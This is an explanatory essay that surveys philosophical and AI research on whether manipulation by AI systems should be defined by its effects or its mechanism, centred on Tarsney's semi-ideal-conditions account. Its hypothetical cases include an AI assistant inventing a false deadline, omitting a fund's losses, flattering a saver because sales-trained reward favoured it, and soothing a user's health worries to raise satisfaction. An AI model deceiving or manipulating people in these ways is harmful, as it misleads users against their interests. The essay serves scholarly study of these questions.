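# Should AI influence on people be classified by its psychological outcome or by its mechanism?

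## What "mechanism" and "outcome" can mean

AI systems that hold conversations, such as chat assistants, companion apps and automated sales agents, change what people believe, want and do. Hundreds of millions of people now deal with AI-generated content every day, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks. Much of this influence is harmless or useful, but some of it looks like manipulation, and researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. One way to classify influence is by its outcome, or what happened to the person. For example, her belief shifted, she bought something, or she became worse at deciding for herself. Another is by its mechanism, or how the change came about. Different mechanisms can produce the same outcome, so the two methods can classify the same case differently. "Outcome" and "mechanism"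 can also each mean several things.

When the manipulator is a human being, this ambiguity rarely causes trouble, because the ordinary idea of manipulation includes the manipulator's state of mind. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for having manipulated a friend, then adds that she didn't mean to and had no idea she was doing it. The apology sounds odd because most people think manipulation is done on purpose. Jongepier and Klenk call this the general intentionality requirement. If it holds, and software cannot form intentions, then software can at most be a manipulator's tool. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, observes that in many cases of algorithmic curation on social media, nobody can identify the manipulative intention or attitude that standard accounts presuppose. Graff concludes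 that we should stop analysing such influence as manipulation, though one could instead change the accounts.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, calls it controversial whether today's AI systems have beliefs, desires, intentions or even goals, and uses a definition of deception that does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a deceiver must mislead another agent with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. It says researchers who cannot establish this by experiment should be careful with mentalistic words. How much these questions about AI minds matter to a theory of influence depends on the theory. One that defines manipulation by its effects, as Tarsney (2024) proposes in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, can largely leave them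 open.

### The vocabulary of influence

*Influence* is any change that one party causes in another's beliefs, feelings, preferences or actions. A doctor whose calm manner settles a nervous patient has influenced him. *Persuasion* is influence through communication, as when the doctor talks the patient into taking a drug. It is *rational persuasion* if it works by giving him reasons and evidence he can assess, such as trial results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, adds the condition that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

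*Coercion* forcibly narrows the options, as when the doctor threatens to withdraw all other treatment. *Deception* deliberately causes a false belief, as when she tells a patient the drug has no side effects, knowing that it has several. *Nudging* changes how a choice is presented without changing the options. A surgeon nudges when she says an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when it is described this way.

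*Manipulation*, the disputed term, is roughly influence that seems to wrong or mislead a person without forcing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, retells a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient, intimidated and still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms with her. The doctor has told no lie and made no real threat. The entry also lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgement, and it is hard to say what they have in common. It is still disputed whether the surgeon's choice of words belongs on that list, and philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge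 manipulative.

Researchers also disagree about how the terms relate. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation among three neighbouring concepts (rational persuasion, deception and coercion) and argues that none of them explains it and no good theory combines them. Every deliberate lie is manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' scheme, but someone who accepts Cohen's view would have to argue for that.

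### Four links from the system to the person

When an AI system influences someone, the influence passes through four links: a source, a technique, the person's processing and an effect.

The *source* is whatever explains why the message was sent. With people this is usually an intention. *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of someone shouting "Hold the door". The speaker's aim explains the shout, so its influence on the listener is not accidental. The essay argues that an influence can also be non-accidental because it has a function, even if no one intends it, and suggests that much problematic online influence, such as microtargeted advertising, is of this kind.

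Another kind of source is an incentive created by training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. For example, a video recommender trained to maximise engagement may do best by drawing viewers into a very long series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already watched. A system can have an incentive without having an intent, and it may never act on the incentive because it lacks data or enough training. Carroll and colleagues reserve "intent" for systems that one can understand as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves some objective. They add that this use of the word makes no claim about the system's moral status.

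The *technique* is a feature of the message that anyone with the transcript can look for, such as a false deadline or an appeal to guilt. *The person's processing* is what happens in her thinking between the message and the effect. For example, she may check the figures, panic, or agree because she is tired. A transcript may contain signs of this processing but doesn't record it. The *effect* is the resulting change in her beliefs, choices, behaviour or wellbeing.

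"Mechanism" can refer to any of the first three links, and writers who define manipulation by how it works often have different ones in mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, emphasises the source. Its critical feature is covert optimisation for an objective that the user never agreed to and has no reason to suspect, although the taxonomy also covers the exploitation of weaknesses and does not require every feature in every case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which proposes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, puts more weight on the person's processing. It describes manipulation as often working covertly and using emotional or cognitive vulnerabilities to get past the person's scrutiny. Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning, but their experiments measure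 technique, counting manipulative cues in the model's messages as a sensible proxy. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) sets a minimal condition for being capable of deception: the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. This condition covers the two ends of the chain without specifying the links between them.

"Psychological outcome" can also mean several things: a changed belief, a changed act, a weakened ability to decide, or harm. Jongepier and Klenk separate direct outcomes, the beliefs, emotions and desires that a person forms, from indirect ones, the things she does because of them, such as paying far too much for a product she doesn't need. (Acts are not strictly psychological, but people who discuss outcomes nearly always include them.) One kind of outcome can occur without another. The intimidated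 patient took the drug without changing his opinion of it. Someone else may change her mind and never act on it, or act and be better off. Akbulut and colleagues define outcome harm as a change in belief or behaviour that results from the influence and is bad for the person. Because they could not ethically cause participants real harm, they measured the change and used it as a proxy for harm.

"Bypassing reason" can describe a mechanism or an outcome, and the literature classifies it both ways. Jongepier and Klenk list it among views that define manipulation by its process, but they list lost autonomy among the outcome views. Carroll and colleagues discuss the clause about bypassed deliberation in an earlier definition by Kenton and co-authors under both covertness and harm. Both classifications are defensible, because if a message stops someone from weighing a decision, her failure to weigh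 it is both a step toward the act and an effect of the message on her mind. The phrase also has more than one meaning. Jongepier and Klenk report the philosopher Moti Gorin's distinction between influence that produces mental states incompatible with the proper working of a person's reason and influence that merely keeps her reason from working. "Working" can in turn mean responding well to the information and preferences she has, or to whatever reasons there really are.

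Asking when a change occurs helps with some of this. A lapse in her deliberation during the conversation is part of her processing. If a year of such conversations leaves her less able to make up her own mind, that is an effect. An effect-only classification sorts influences by their effects alone and ignores motives and internal states, but even it would have reason to count this loss if it shows in how she later copes with decisions. If it also counts the momentary lapse, it is no longer effect-only in any useful sense.

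### One transfer, four conversations

In a hypothetical case, a saver has £10,000 in a steady fund. After talking to an AI assistant, she moves £4,000 of it into a riskier fund. The conversation has four versions.

1. The assistant gives her accurate, relevant facts: what each fund charges, how far each has fallen in bad years, how long she should be prepared to leave the money alone.
2. The assistant tells her that the riskier fund closes to new investors at midnight. No such deadline exists.
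3. Everything the assistant tells her is true, but it describes the riskier fund's good years and leaves out the losses.
4. The assistant compliments her on her financial judgement until she feels sure of herself. Nobody intended this. The developers trained the assistant on whether conversations ended in a sale, and flattery raised the number of sales.

The elements of Version 4 are realistic, though it may look the most contrived. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have begun to deploy AI sales agents, and that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. Carroll and colleagues describe how a model can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the human writing it trains on.

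In all four versions the saver moves the same £4,000 and later gains or loses the same amount, so sorting by the act or by the money puts all four in one class. Sorting by what she now believes probably separates them. In version 2 she believes something false about a deadline. In version 3 each of her beliefs about the fund may be true while the overall picture is still lopsided. In version 4 her mistake, if she makes one, is about herself. A defender of effect-only classification therefore has to say which effects count before anyone can test the view on this case.

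The other links vary more or less independently. A single sentence reveals the technique in version 2, but detecting it in version 3 requires comparing what the assistant said with what it left out. The technique also doesn't determine how the saver processes what she reads. The saver in version 1 might skip every figure and move the money because the assistant sounded confident, while the saver in version 3 might reason faultlessly from the half of the evidence she has.

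Version 2 also leaves the source of the deadline open. The company may have told the assistant to hurry customers along, or the model may have hallucinated the deadline, in which case it would have been just as likely to appear if it had discouraged her from buying. The words on the screen, her alarm and the transfer are the same in both cases. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the company's trick and the model's error are the same kind of influence, because one classifies by source and the other doesn't.

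### What it is, what is wrong with it, how to find it

People arguing about such cases often conflate three questions: what manipulation is, what makes it wrong, and how anyone could detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first two the identification question and the evaluation question, and Cohen starts with the same two. The answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. For example, suppose that manipulation is every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and that it is always wrong. Then dressing up for a job interview is wrong. Hardly anyone will accept that, so we have to reject one of the two suppositions.

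Whether an influence is manipulative is still a separate question from whether its outcome is good or bad. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, which seems both manipulative and justified. People who agree that a paternalistic nudge is good for its target still disagree about whether it is wrongfully manipulative, and they would have no reason to if the wrong lay entirely in harm to the target. Harm can therefore make manipulation worse without being what makes it manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk add that a person's interests can suffer in many ways, only some of them manipulative. If the riskier fund doubles in value, the saver in version 2 benefits, even though the deadline that led them to choose it was false.

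Detecting manipulation depends on the available evidence, but that evidence shouldn't settle the definition. Akbulut and colleagues give a practical reason for examining process before a company releases a model: evaluators can reliably observe the model's behaviour at that stage, but its effects on the public haven't happened yet. That is a good reason to count manipulative cues, though it doesn't show that manipulation consists of them. Covertness is harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers could ask people whether they were aware of what a system was doing to them, but people may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

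Each version of the savings case requires different evidence. For version 2, an investigator needs the transcript and the fund's actual terms. For version 3, she needs the transcript and the figures the assistant omitted. In version 4, the transcript contains some compliments, which a polite human adviser might also have given. To learn why the assistant gave them, she would have to look at how the developers trained it. The saver's bank statement wouldn't help her, because it is the same in every version.

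## Defining manipulation by its effects

A bank statement records what the saver did with her money, but to classify the influence on her by its effects, we also need something to compare her choice with. Tarsney compares it with what she would endorse doing if she had the relevant information and enough time to think. His account appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. He means it as a standard for training and regulating AI systems, not an exact match for the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", and he is willing to cover behaviour that nobody would call manipulative in a human.

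### Why AI might need a stricter standard

Ordinary rules against deception depend on the speaker's intentions. If a scammer has a language model write his phishing emails, the intention is his, and prosecutors can treat the emails as his own. But a model may also invent a slanderous claim about a real person when nobody wanted to deceive anyone. Or a political campaign may have a model write a personal text message to every voter without anyone on the staff knowing that some of the messages are false. A rule about intentions is hard to apply in these cases because there may be no intention to deceive.

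Tarsney's other reason is that human norms tolerate a good deal of mild deception. A lawyer tells the jury he is confident they will find his client innocent, whether or not he is. A car manufacturer advertises its safety award and doesn't mention that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. We can afford this because we expect it and know roughly how to discount it, and because people are similar enough in intelligence that nobody can do much damage with carefully selected truths. (Someone who wants your life savings will usually have to lie to you.)

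Tarsney doubts that these protections will hold against AI systems, which can produce enormous numbers of personalised messages, may become extremely good at persuasion, and may gain our unthinking trust. He says he follows his own navigation app so blindly that it could easily take him past particular billboards. Much of this is a prediction about future systems, but the worry about the number of messages already applied to the models of 2024.

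### What the definition has to do

One of Tarsney's three requirements is that the definition cover more than literal falsehood, because true statements can mislead. For example, a politician may say that some people might pay higher taxes under a plan that raises everyone's, or a news channel may report one crime after another by members of a single group. Evans and co-authors had earlier proposed holding AI systems to a narrower standard of truthfulness and letting users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day's research would change their minds. Tarsney likes the idea but thinks it isn't enough, because people reading an advertisement can't ask follow-up questions and people talking to a chatbot may not think to.

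The definition must also do without claims about the system's mental states. Particular beliefs and intentions would be hard to establish even if everyone agreed that AI systems had some, but Tarsney's main reason is more practical: a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He concedes in a footnote that internal states might help with prediction, since a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances. (Critics who want a definition to single out strategic deception need more than this, and Thormann (2026) tries to characterise it through an AI's beliefs and desires.)

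The last requirement is that the standard be subjective. On an objective standard, a statement is manipulative if it leads people to do things that are in fact bad for them or morally bad. A system could avoid manipulation by that standard and still mislead people for their own good. It might conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people keep the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate how quickly exercise improves health. To separate these benign cases from malign ones, someone would have to decide which beliefs are justified and what is good for people. In practice, that would be developers and regulators, and AI systems would then promote their values. Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he thinks AI systems shouldn't practise it on us for the foreseeable future.

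So Tarsney takes the standard from the person herself, under better conditions than she usually has. She is in *semi-ideal conditions* with respect to a question or a choice if she has all the available relevant information in front of her and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the question is. "Available" means available to humanity, for instance on the public internet. She may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusion from the information. Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers can put real people in something close to them and find out what they think. Researchers can't do that with the perfectly informed, perfectly rational agents that philosophers often imagine.

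### The definitions

Tarsney calls a statement, which can be output of any length, *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from the ones she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. He calls it *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour in that choice further from what she would endorse under those conditions. He uses "misleading" for both faults together.

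A person *endorses* a choice, in the sense used here, if under semi-ideal conditions she would judge it rational or otherwise appropriate for her actual circumstances. This is usually, but not always, the choice she would make herself under semi-ideal conditions. For example, a saver who has already studied every document has no reason to study them again, but she could sensibly advise her less informed self to read them before moving any money.

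*Further away* is easiest to define for a yes-or-no question. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 30% likely and would think it 60% likely under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that tends to lower her estimate to 20% is deceptive. So is one that tends to raise it to 95%, because it leaves her 35 points off instead of 30. One that tends to raise it to 80% isn't deceptive, because it leaves her only 20 points off, even though it overshoots. For more complex questions, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence.

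The distance between choices is less clear, so he settles for ranking them. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make the listener choose something that, from the semi-ideal vantage point, she would regard as worse than what she would have chosen if the speaker hadn't intervened.

### Working the savings case

Suppose the saver would have moved nothing into the riskier fund without talking to the assistant, but under semi-ideal conditions she would endorse moving £1,000. Without the conversation, she would have been £1,000 short of that amount. After it, she moves £4,000, which is £3,000 too much. The conversation has taken her further from what she would endorse, and if it tends to do that, it is manipulative with respect to this choice.

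Now suppose she would endorse moving £5,000. She was £5,000 short of that amount before the conversation and is now only £1,000 short. Because the conversation brought her closer, it isn't manipulative with respect to the transfer under this definition, even if the assistant invented the midnight deadline that hurried her into it. The £4,000 transfer takes her further from the amount she would endorse only if that amount is less than £2,000, and brings her closer if it is more.

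Measuring mistakes in pounds goes slightly beyond Tarsney's ranking. A saver whose ideal is £1,000 might think investing £4,000 a smaller mistake than investing nothing, in which case the transfer would pass. For most savers, the two methods should give the same result.

The invented deadline is deceptive under the separate definition of deception, whether or not it is manipulative about the transfer. The assistant made the saver believe that the fund closes at midnight, and she would believe that it doesn't if she had the fund's published terms in front of her. A regulator could forbid the statement on that ground alone.

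The definition also applies to version 3, because leaving out the fund's losses will tend to move the saver's estimate of the chance that the fund will fall by a fifth in a year further from the estimate she would endorse. The flattery in version 4 is harder to assess, because there is little public information about her financial judgement, and even semi-ideal conditions might not correct an inflated opinion of it.

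### Effects without a standard

Derick Jones takes a starker position in *Effect-Based Manipulation*, a white paper he self-published in January 2026. He classifies manipulation only by its effects, using observable behaviour, how often it recurs, and its impact on a person's autonomy, decision-making and creative agency. The paper is very short and relies on scenarios, so it is useful as a statement of a position, but not as evidence of what chatbots do to people.

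Defining manipulation by its effects has some appeal. If a user gradually loses the habit of deciding things for herself, the loss matters to her even if nobody intended it. An evaluator can also look for such losses without access to the model's internals or a theory of machine minds.

Jones's main claim is that some chatbot behaviour produces the same psychological outcomes as manipulation. One can accept that and still deny that the behaviour is manipulation. A drought and a thief can both leave a farmer without a crop, but the drought is not a kind of theft. Jones needs the further premise that an influence's outcome determines what kind of influence it is, which his opponents reject. Also, if the outcomes on his list are identified as "the outcomes of manipulation", we must already have some other way of recognising manipulation. Tarsney avoids this problem by defining the bad effect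 without mentioning manipulation, as movement away from what the person would endorse.

### Failed attempts

Suppose the saver reads about the midnight deadline, checks the fund's website, finds no deadline and leaves her money where it is. The assistant hasn't affected her savings, but many people would still say it did something manipulative. Some philosophers define manipulation as an attempt, whether or not it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early paper by Robert Noggle, who described manipulative action as the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the norms that govern them.

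This objection is very damaging to a definition based on actual effects. The assistant could send the same false deadline to two savers, and it would count as manipulation only in the conversation where the saver didn't check. Tarsney's phrase "tends to" solves most of the problem. If false deadlines generally hurry people into choices they wouldn't endorse, this one is manipulative even though the saver saw through it.

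On Tarsney's definition, a message too clumsy to fool anyone isn't manipulative, even if its sender wanted to fool people, because it has no tendency to do so. He could reply that such a message harms nobody and that any fault lies with the sender. That seems reasonable for spam. It seems less reasonable for an AI system whose clumsy attempts may be a sign of more skilful ones to come. An evaluator would also want to know what was driving that system.

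The opposite problem arises when a system produces the effect by accident. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider a system that, while trying out actions during training, happens to do something covert and harmful that its objective rewards. They think a definition that counts this as manipulation is somewhat too lax, because the system doesn't behave that way consistently. A message's tendency to mislead its readers is different from a system's tendency to send such messages. Tarsney defines manipulation for statements, so a single misleading message can qualify, but when he discusses how to evaluate a whole system, he looks for general patterns.

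### Honest arguments that end badly

Suppose the saver in version 1, who has heard only accurate and relevant facts, moves her £4,000 and the fund collapses a month later. If we defined manipulation by the harm that follows, we would have to call the conversation manipulative. Under Tarsney's definition we would not have to, because he compares her choice with what she would endorse given the available information, which does not include next month's prices.

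She might also misread the table of charges, so that an honest conversation leaves her further from the £1,000 she would have endorsed with a week and all the documents. Tarsney asks about tendencies, so again one saver's misreading doesn't make it manipulative to give her the facts. Accurate information is half of what makes conditions semi-ideal, so giving it to people will usually bring them closer to the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney argues that leading people towards such choices is generally easier than leading them away, since an honest adviser only has to present the information and give them time.

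Some honest statements do tend to mislead, though. A true figure about a rare side effect, given without context, might frighten most readers. An assistant that reported the figure alone would move them away from what they would endorse, even if its developers wanted only accuracy. Tarsney can accept this result because calling a statement misleading in his sense doesn't blame anyone. People who hear "manipulative" as an accusation will find the result odd.

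Tarsney allows that people may reason badly under semi-ideal conditions, which creates a more awkward case. A saver might spend a week with every relevant document and still choose whichever fund rose most last year. If an assistant talks her out of it with a sound argument, it moves her away from the choice she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The argument therefore counts as manipulative if it tends to have this effect on her. A defender might answer that semi-ideal conditions would include the assistant's argument if someone had published it. But she might have ignored it among hundreds of documents and listened only when someone explained it patiently. Tarsney would need a standard of good reasoning to disregard her semi-ideal judgement because she reasoned badly, and he designed the account to avoid relying on one.

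### Manipulation that helps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he makes her feel guilty by telling her, truthfully, how much her friends have worried. Under semi-ideal conditions she would presumably endorse staying away, so by Tarsney's definition Irving hasn't manipulated her with respect to that choice.

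The encyclopedia's entry suggests a more mixed judgement. What Irving did seems right on balance, but it seems he would have done better to find a non-manipulative way of helping her. If so, something counted against his method even though its effect was good. The effect on her choice can't explain this, and neither can deception if he left her with no mistaken belief.

Some researchers count deception as harmful regardless of the result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) attributes to deception a high level of *process harm*, meaning harm done by the way a person is influenced, because deception always bypasses the person's capacity to decide rationally. On this view, the false deadline harmed the saver even if it brought her closer to the £5,000 she would have endorsed.

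A defender of the effect-based view can look at more of the saver's choices. The deadline changed how much she moved, but it also made her decide that night without reading anything. From the semi-ideal vantage point she would probably advise her actual self to take a week, so the deadline was manipulative with respect to the choice between deciding now and deciding later. This is a good reply, and it relies on Tarsney's careful definition of "endorse", but it could go too far. If we allow choices as finely described as "whether to act out of fear of a false deadline", we can restate any complaint about the process as a complaint about an effect, and the two approaches then differ only in wording.

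Tarsney would more likely keep his position. He objects to definitions based on bypassing someone's deliberation because they may count acceptable influence as manipulation. People might follow an AI system's advice without deliberating because the system is so trustworthy, or the system might use their intuitions and habits to lead them to wise choices. Someone who asks a reliable medical assistant whether two drugs are safe together doesn't usually want to deliberate about the answer, and if the answer is right, it is hard to see what she has to complain about.

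By the same reasoning, an assistant that nags and flatters its users would not count as manipulative, as long as it does so only to steer them towards choices they would endorse. It would not count as deceptive either if the flattery left them with no false beliefs. Anyone who thinks such an assistant is still manipulating people has to reject the effect-based definition as an account of what manipulation is, though it could still be a good account of which influences a regulator should worry about most.

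### One message, many readers

Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of organ donation. When a form registers people as donors unless they opt out, registrations rise greatly, largely because people tend to keep the default. If we extend Tarsney's definition from statements to forms, the form helps people who would endorse registering and misleads those who wouldn't.

Averaging over readers can hide this. Suppose the assistant tells 1,000 savers about the false deadline, and each moves £4,000 they would otherwise have left where it was. Under semi-ideal conditions, 600 of them would endorse moving £5,000 and 400 would endorse moving £1,000. Each of the 600 ends up £4,000 closer to the amount they would endorse, and each of the 400 ends up £2,000 further away. The savers are £1,600 closer on average, so the false deadline looks beneficial even though it led 400 of them away from what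 they would endorse.

The obvious remedy is to apply the definition to each person and report how many people the message misled as well as its average effect. This fits Tarsney's wording, which refers to the addressee's own beliefs and choices. He suggests that researchers could measure such effects by comparing what people believe or choose before and after reading the system's output with what they endorse under the best approximation to semi-ideal conditions that they can arrange. They would repeat this for many people and many questions. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and thinks it hopeless to do this for all the customised models in use. He proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context to them.

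Personalisation makes it harder to define what a message tends to do. If an assistant reads a saver's emails one evening and writes a sentence just for her, nobody else will receive it. To define the sentence's tendency, we have to imagine sending it to similar people, or to her on similar evenings, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Carroll and colleagues note that legal tests that refer to a "reasonable person" have the same problem. An evaluator may do better to ask about the assistant's overall practice of tailoring messages, since that practice affects many people.

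The result also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Tarsney measures a change in belief from the person's initial belief, and a change in choice from what she would have chosen without the speaker's intervention. Without the assistant, the saver might have left her money alone, or she might have asked her brother-in-law, who would have talked her into moving £8,000. If she would endorse moving £1,000, his advice would have left her £7,000 away from that amount. The assistant's false deadline leaves her only £3,000 away, so compared with his advice, it brings her closer to the choice she would endorse.

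In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin raises this problem about a study that found chatbots 49% more sycophantic than humans. The humans were mostly anonymous strangers on the internet and advice columnists, and a user's own friends might flatter her more than the chatbot does. Tappin thinks the study is well designed for comparing more and less sycophantic AI, but that comparison doesn't show whether people are worse off for using chatbots.

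Both comparisons are legitimate, and the better one depends on the purpose. We can judge the invented deadline by comparing the conversation with the same one without the deadline. To judge whether the bank should offer the assistant at all, we need to know whom its customers would otherwise have asked. But the choice isn't always neutral. Carroll and colleagues point out that the "absence" of a recommender system could mean random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and that people's political views may shift under any of them.

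### Influence that changes the judge

The assistant changed the saver's beliefs and choices but left her standard fixed. Some influence changes the standard as well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, she goes back to eating badly, and she ends up truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

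People often use endorsement to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a persuaded person understands how and why her beliefs changed and authentically endorses the new ones, whereas a manipulated person feels "played" when she reflects on it. But a manipulated person may not feel played if the influence has removed the concern that would have made her object.

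The paper on changing reward functions gives a second, more precise example of the problem. Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more of them. He values the first such recommendation at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps to do it in, because the later ratings then outweigh the first. If we instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, and he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best according to all the preferences the person might come to have. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each either permits undesirable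 influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system's best option is to do nothing.

Tarsney doesn't say whether the semi-ideal judge should be the person before the influence or after it. The natural fix is to choose the person before it. The earlier Alice, fully informed, would reject the soothing, and the earlier Bob would reject the conspiracy theories. But the earlier person could then reject any change that conflicts with their old values, even a change for the better. Someone who starts therapy endorsing his unhealthy patterns of thought might reject, even on reflection, the influence that would later free him from them.

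Another repair is to ask the person afterwards, but first tell her how the change came about. If Alice learned that the assistant had played down her health problems because satisfied users earned it more reward, she might well feel manipulated after all. This fits Tarsney's account, because such facts are relevant information, and it fits his proposed rules requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the model and prompt behind it. But if Alice hears the whole story and still approves, this version of the test doesn't count her as manipulated. Someone who thinks she was manipulated anyway must appeal to her history, which is a separate argument.

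Economists and lawyers have met the same difficulty in debates about nudges, which defenders say make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates three kinds of case. In the first, a nudge helps people act on clear preferences they already have. In the second, it helps them overcome a self-control problem. In the third, they would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

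Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is enrolled by default in a cheap, limited health plan. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she would have been just as content with an expensive plan, her contentment doesn't show which default was better for her. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar conclusion about life-changing experiences, where people may be happy with their choice either way. Tarsney's definition should therefore work well enough for clear preferences and problems of self-control, but badly where the influence creates the preference.

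A more radical objection is that people may have no settled preference to find. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that judging nudges by people's own "purified" preferences conflicts with the finding in behavioural economics that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. This objection applies less to Tarsney than to the nudge theorists, because he asks what a person would endorse in a situation that researchers can roughly set up, so he needn't assume that she already has a hidden ranking. But researchers still have to present the information somehow, and the presentation may affect the answer. For example, a surgeon who gives a patient both the survival rate and the fatality rate has to mention one of them first.

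If the order in which a person reads the information affects her answer, she may have several semi-ideal answers. A defender of the definition could have researchers vary the order and call a statement manipulative only if it takes her further from every answer she gives. Suppose the saver would endorse anything from £500 to £1,500, depending on whether she read about the good years or the losses first. Transferring £4,000 is then further from all of her answers than transferring nothing. If her answers ran from £1,000 to £3,000, the transfer would be further from some and closer to others, and the definition would not settle whether she had been manipulated.

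## Defining manipulation by how it works on the person

Someone who thinks the false deadline was manipulative, whatever the saver would have endorsed, needs a definition based on how the deadline influenced her. Most of the definitions philosophers have offered require something to go wrong in the person's mental processing, but they differ on what. Depending on the definition, she doesn't notice the influence, responds without reasoning, makes a mistake, or gives in because refusing is unpleasant. Many also require that somebody intended the influence, and this requirement often determines whether an AI system's influence counts as manipulation.

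### Influence that people don't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

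This definition fits targeted advertising well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenage users felt anxious, useless or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. If a company did, a teenager would see the advertisement without knowing why it had appeared that evening and would have no easy way to find out.

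The definition also covers lies, because a false belief steers a person without her knowing it. Susser and colleagues say that nutrition labels are nudges but not manipulation, because they openly help people think. They find it plausible that another nudge, putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria, manipulates customers, though it may still be justified.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, collects cases where the influence isn't hidden. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing, and buyers may warm to the house even if they know exactly why she did it. A company makes its subscription so tedious to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. In an earlier paper, *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements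 for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands why she is seeing them, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

Susser and colleagues expected this kind of objection. They suspect that people who seem to use guilt or temptation openly are usually trying and failing to hide what they are doing. Once the target notices, she can take the influence into account like any other, so the attempt to manipulate her has failed. That is plausible for a clumsy flatterer, but it doesn't fit the subscription. The company has no need to hide the tedium, because it works only if the customer experiences it.

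Klenk also objects that, under this definition, whether a salesman manipulates a car buyer depends on how alert the buyer is. If the buyer sees through the salesman's appeal to his pride, there was no manipulation. Susser and colleagues can answer that we may still blame the salesman for the attempt. The practical worry is harder to answer. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it is enough to end it, and governments may prefer teaching the public to spot tricks to stopping companies from using them. If an assistant announced at the start of every conversation that its training rewarded it for sales, and its compliments still worked, a regulator who relied on this definition would have little basis for objecting to them.

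It is also unclear what has to stay hidden. Klenk suggests it could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how the message came to exist. If hiding the last were enough, every unlabelled AI-generated sentence that influenced someone would be manipulative.

### Bypassing reason

Many writers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Influence that literally bypasses reasoning is rare. The usual example is subliminal advertising that makes people buy a drink without thinking, but it probably doesn't work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of the ten everyday tactics it lists bypasses reasoning that completely. A guilt trip, for example, works because its target thinks about what she has done.

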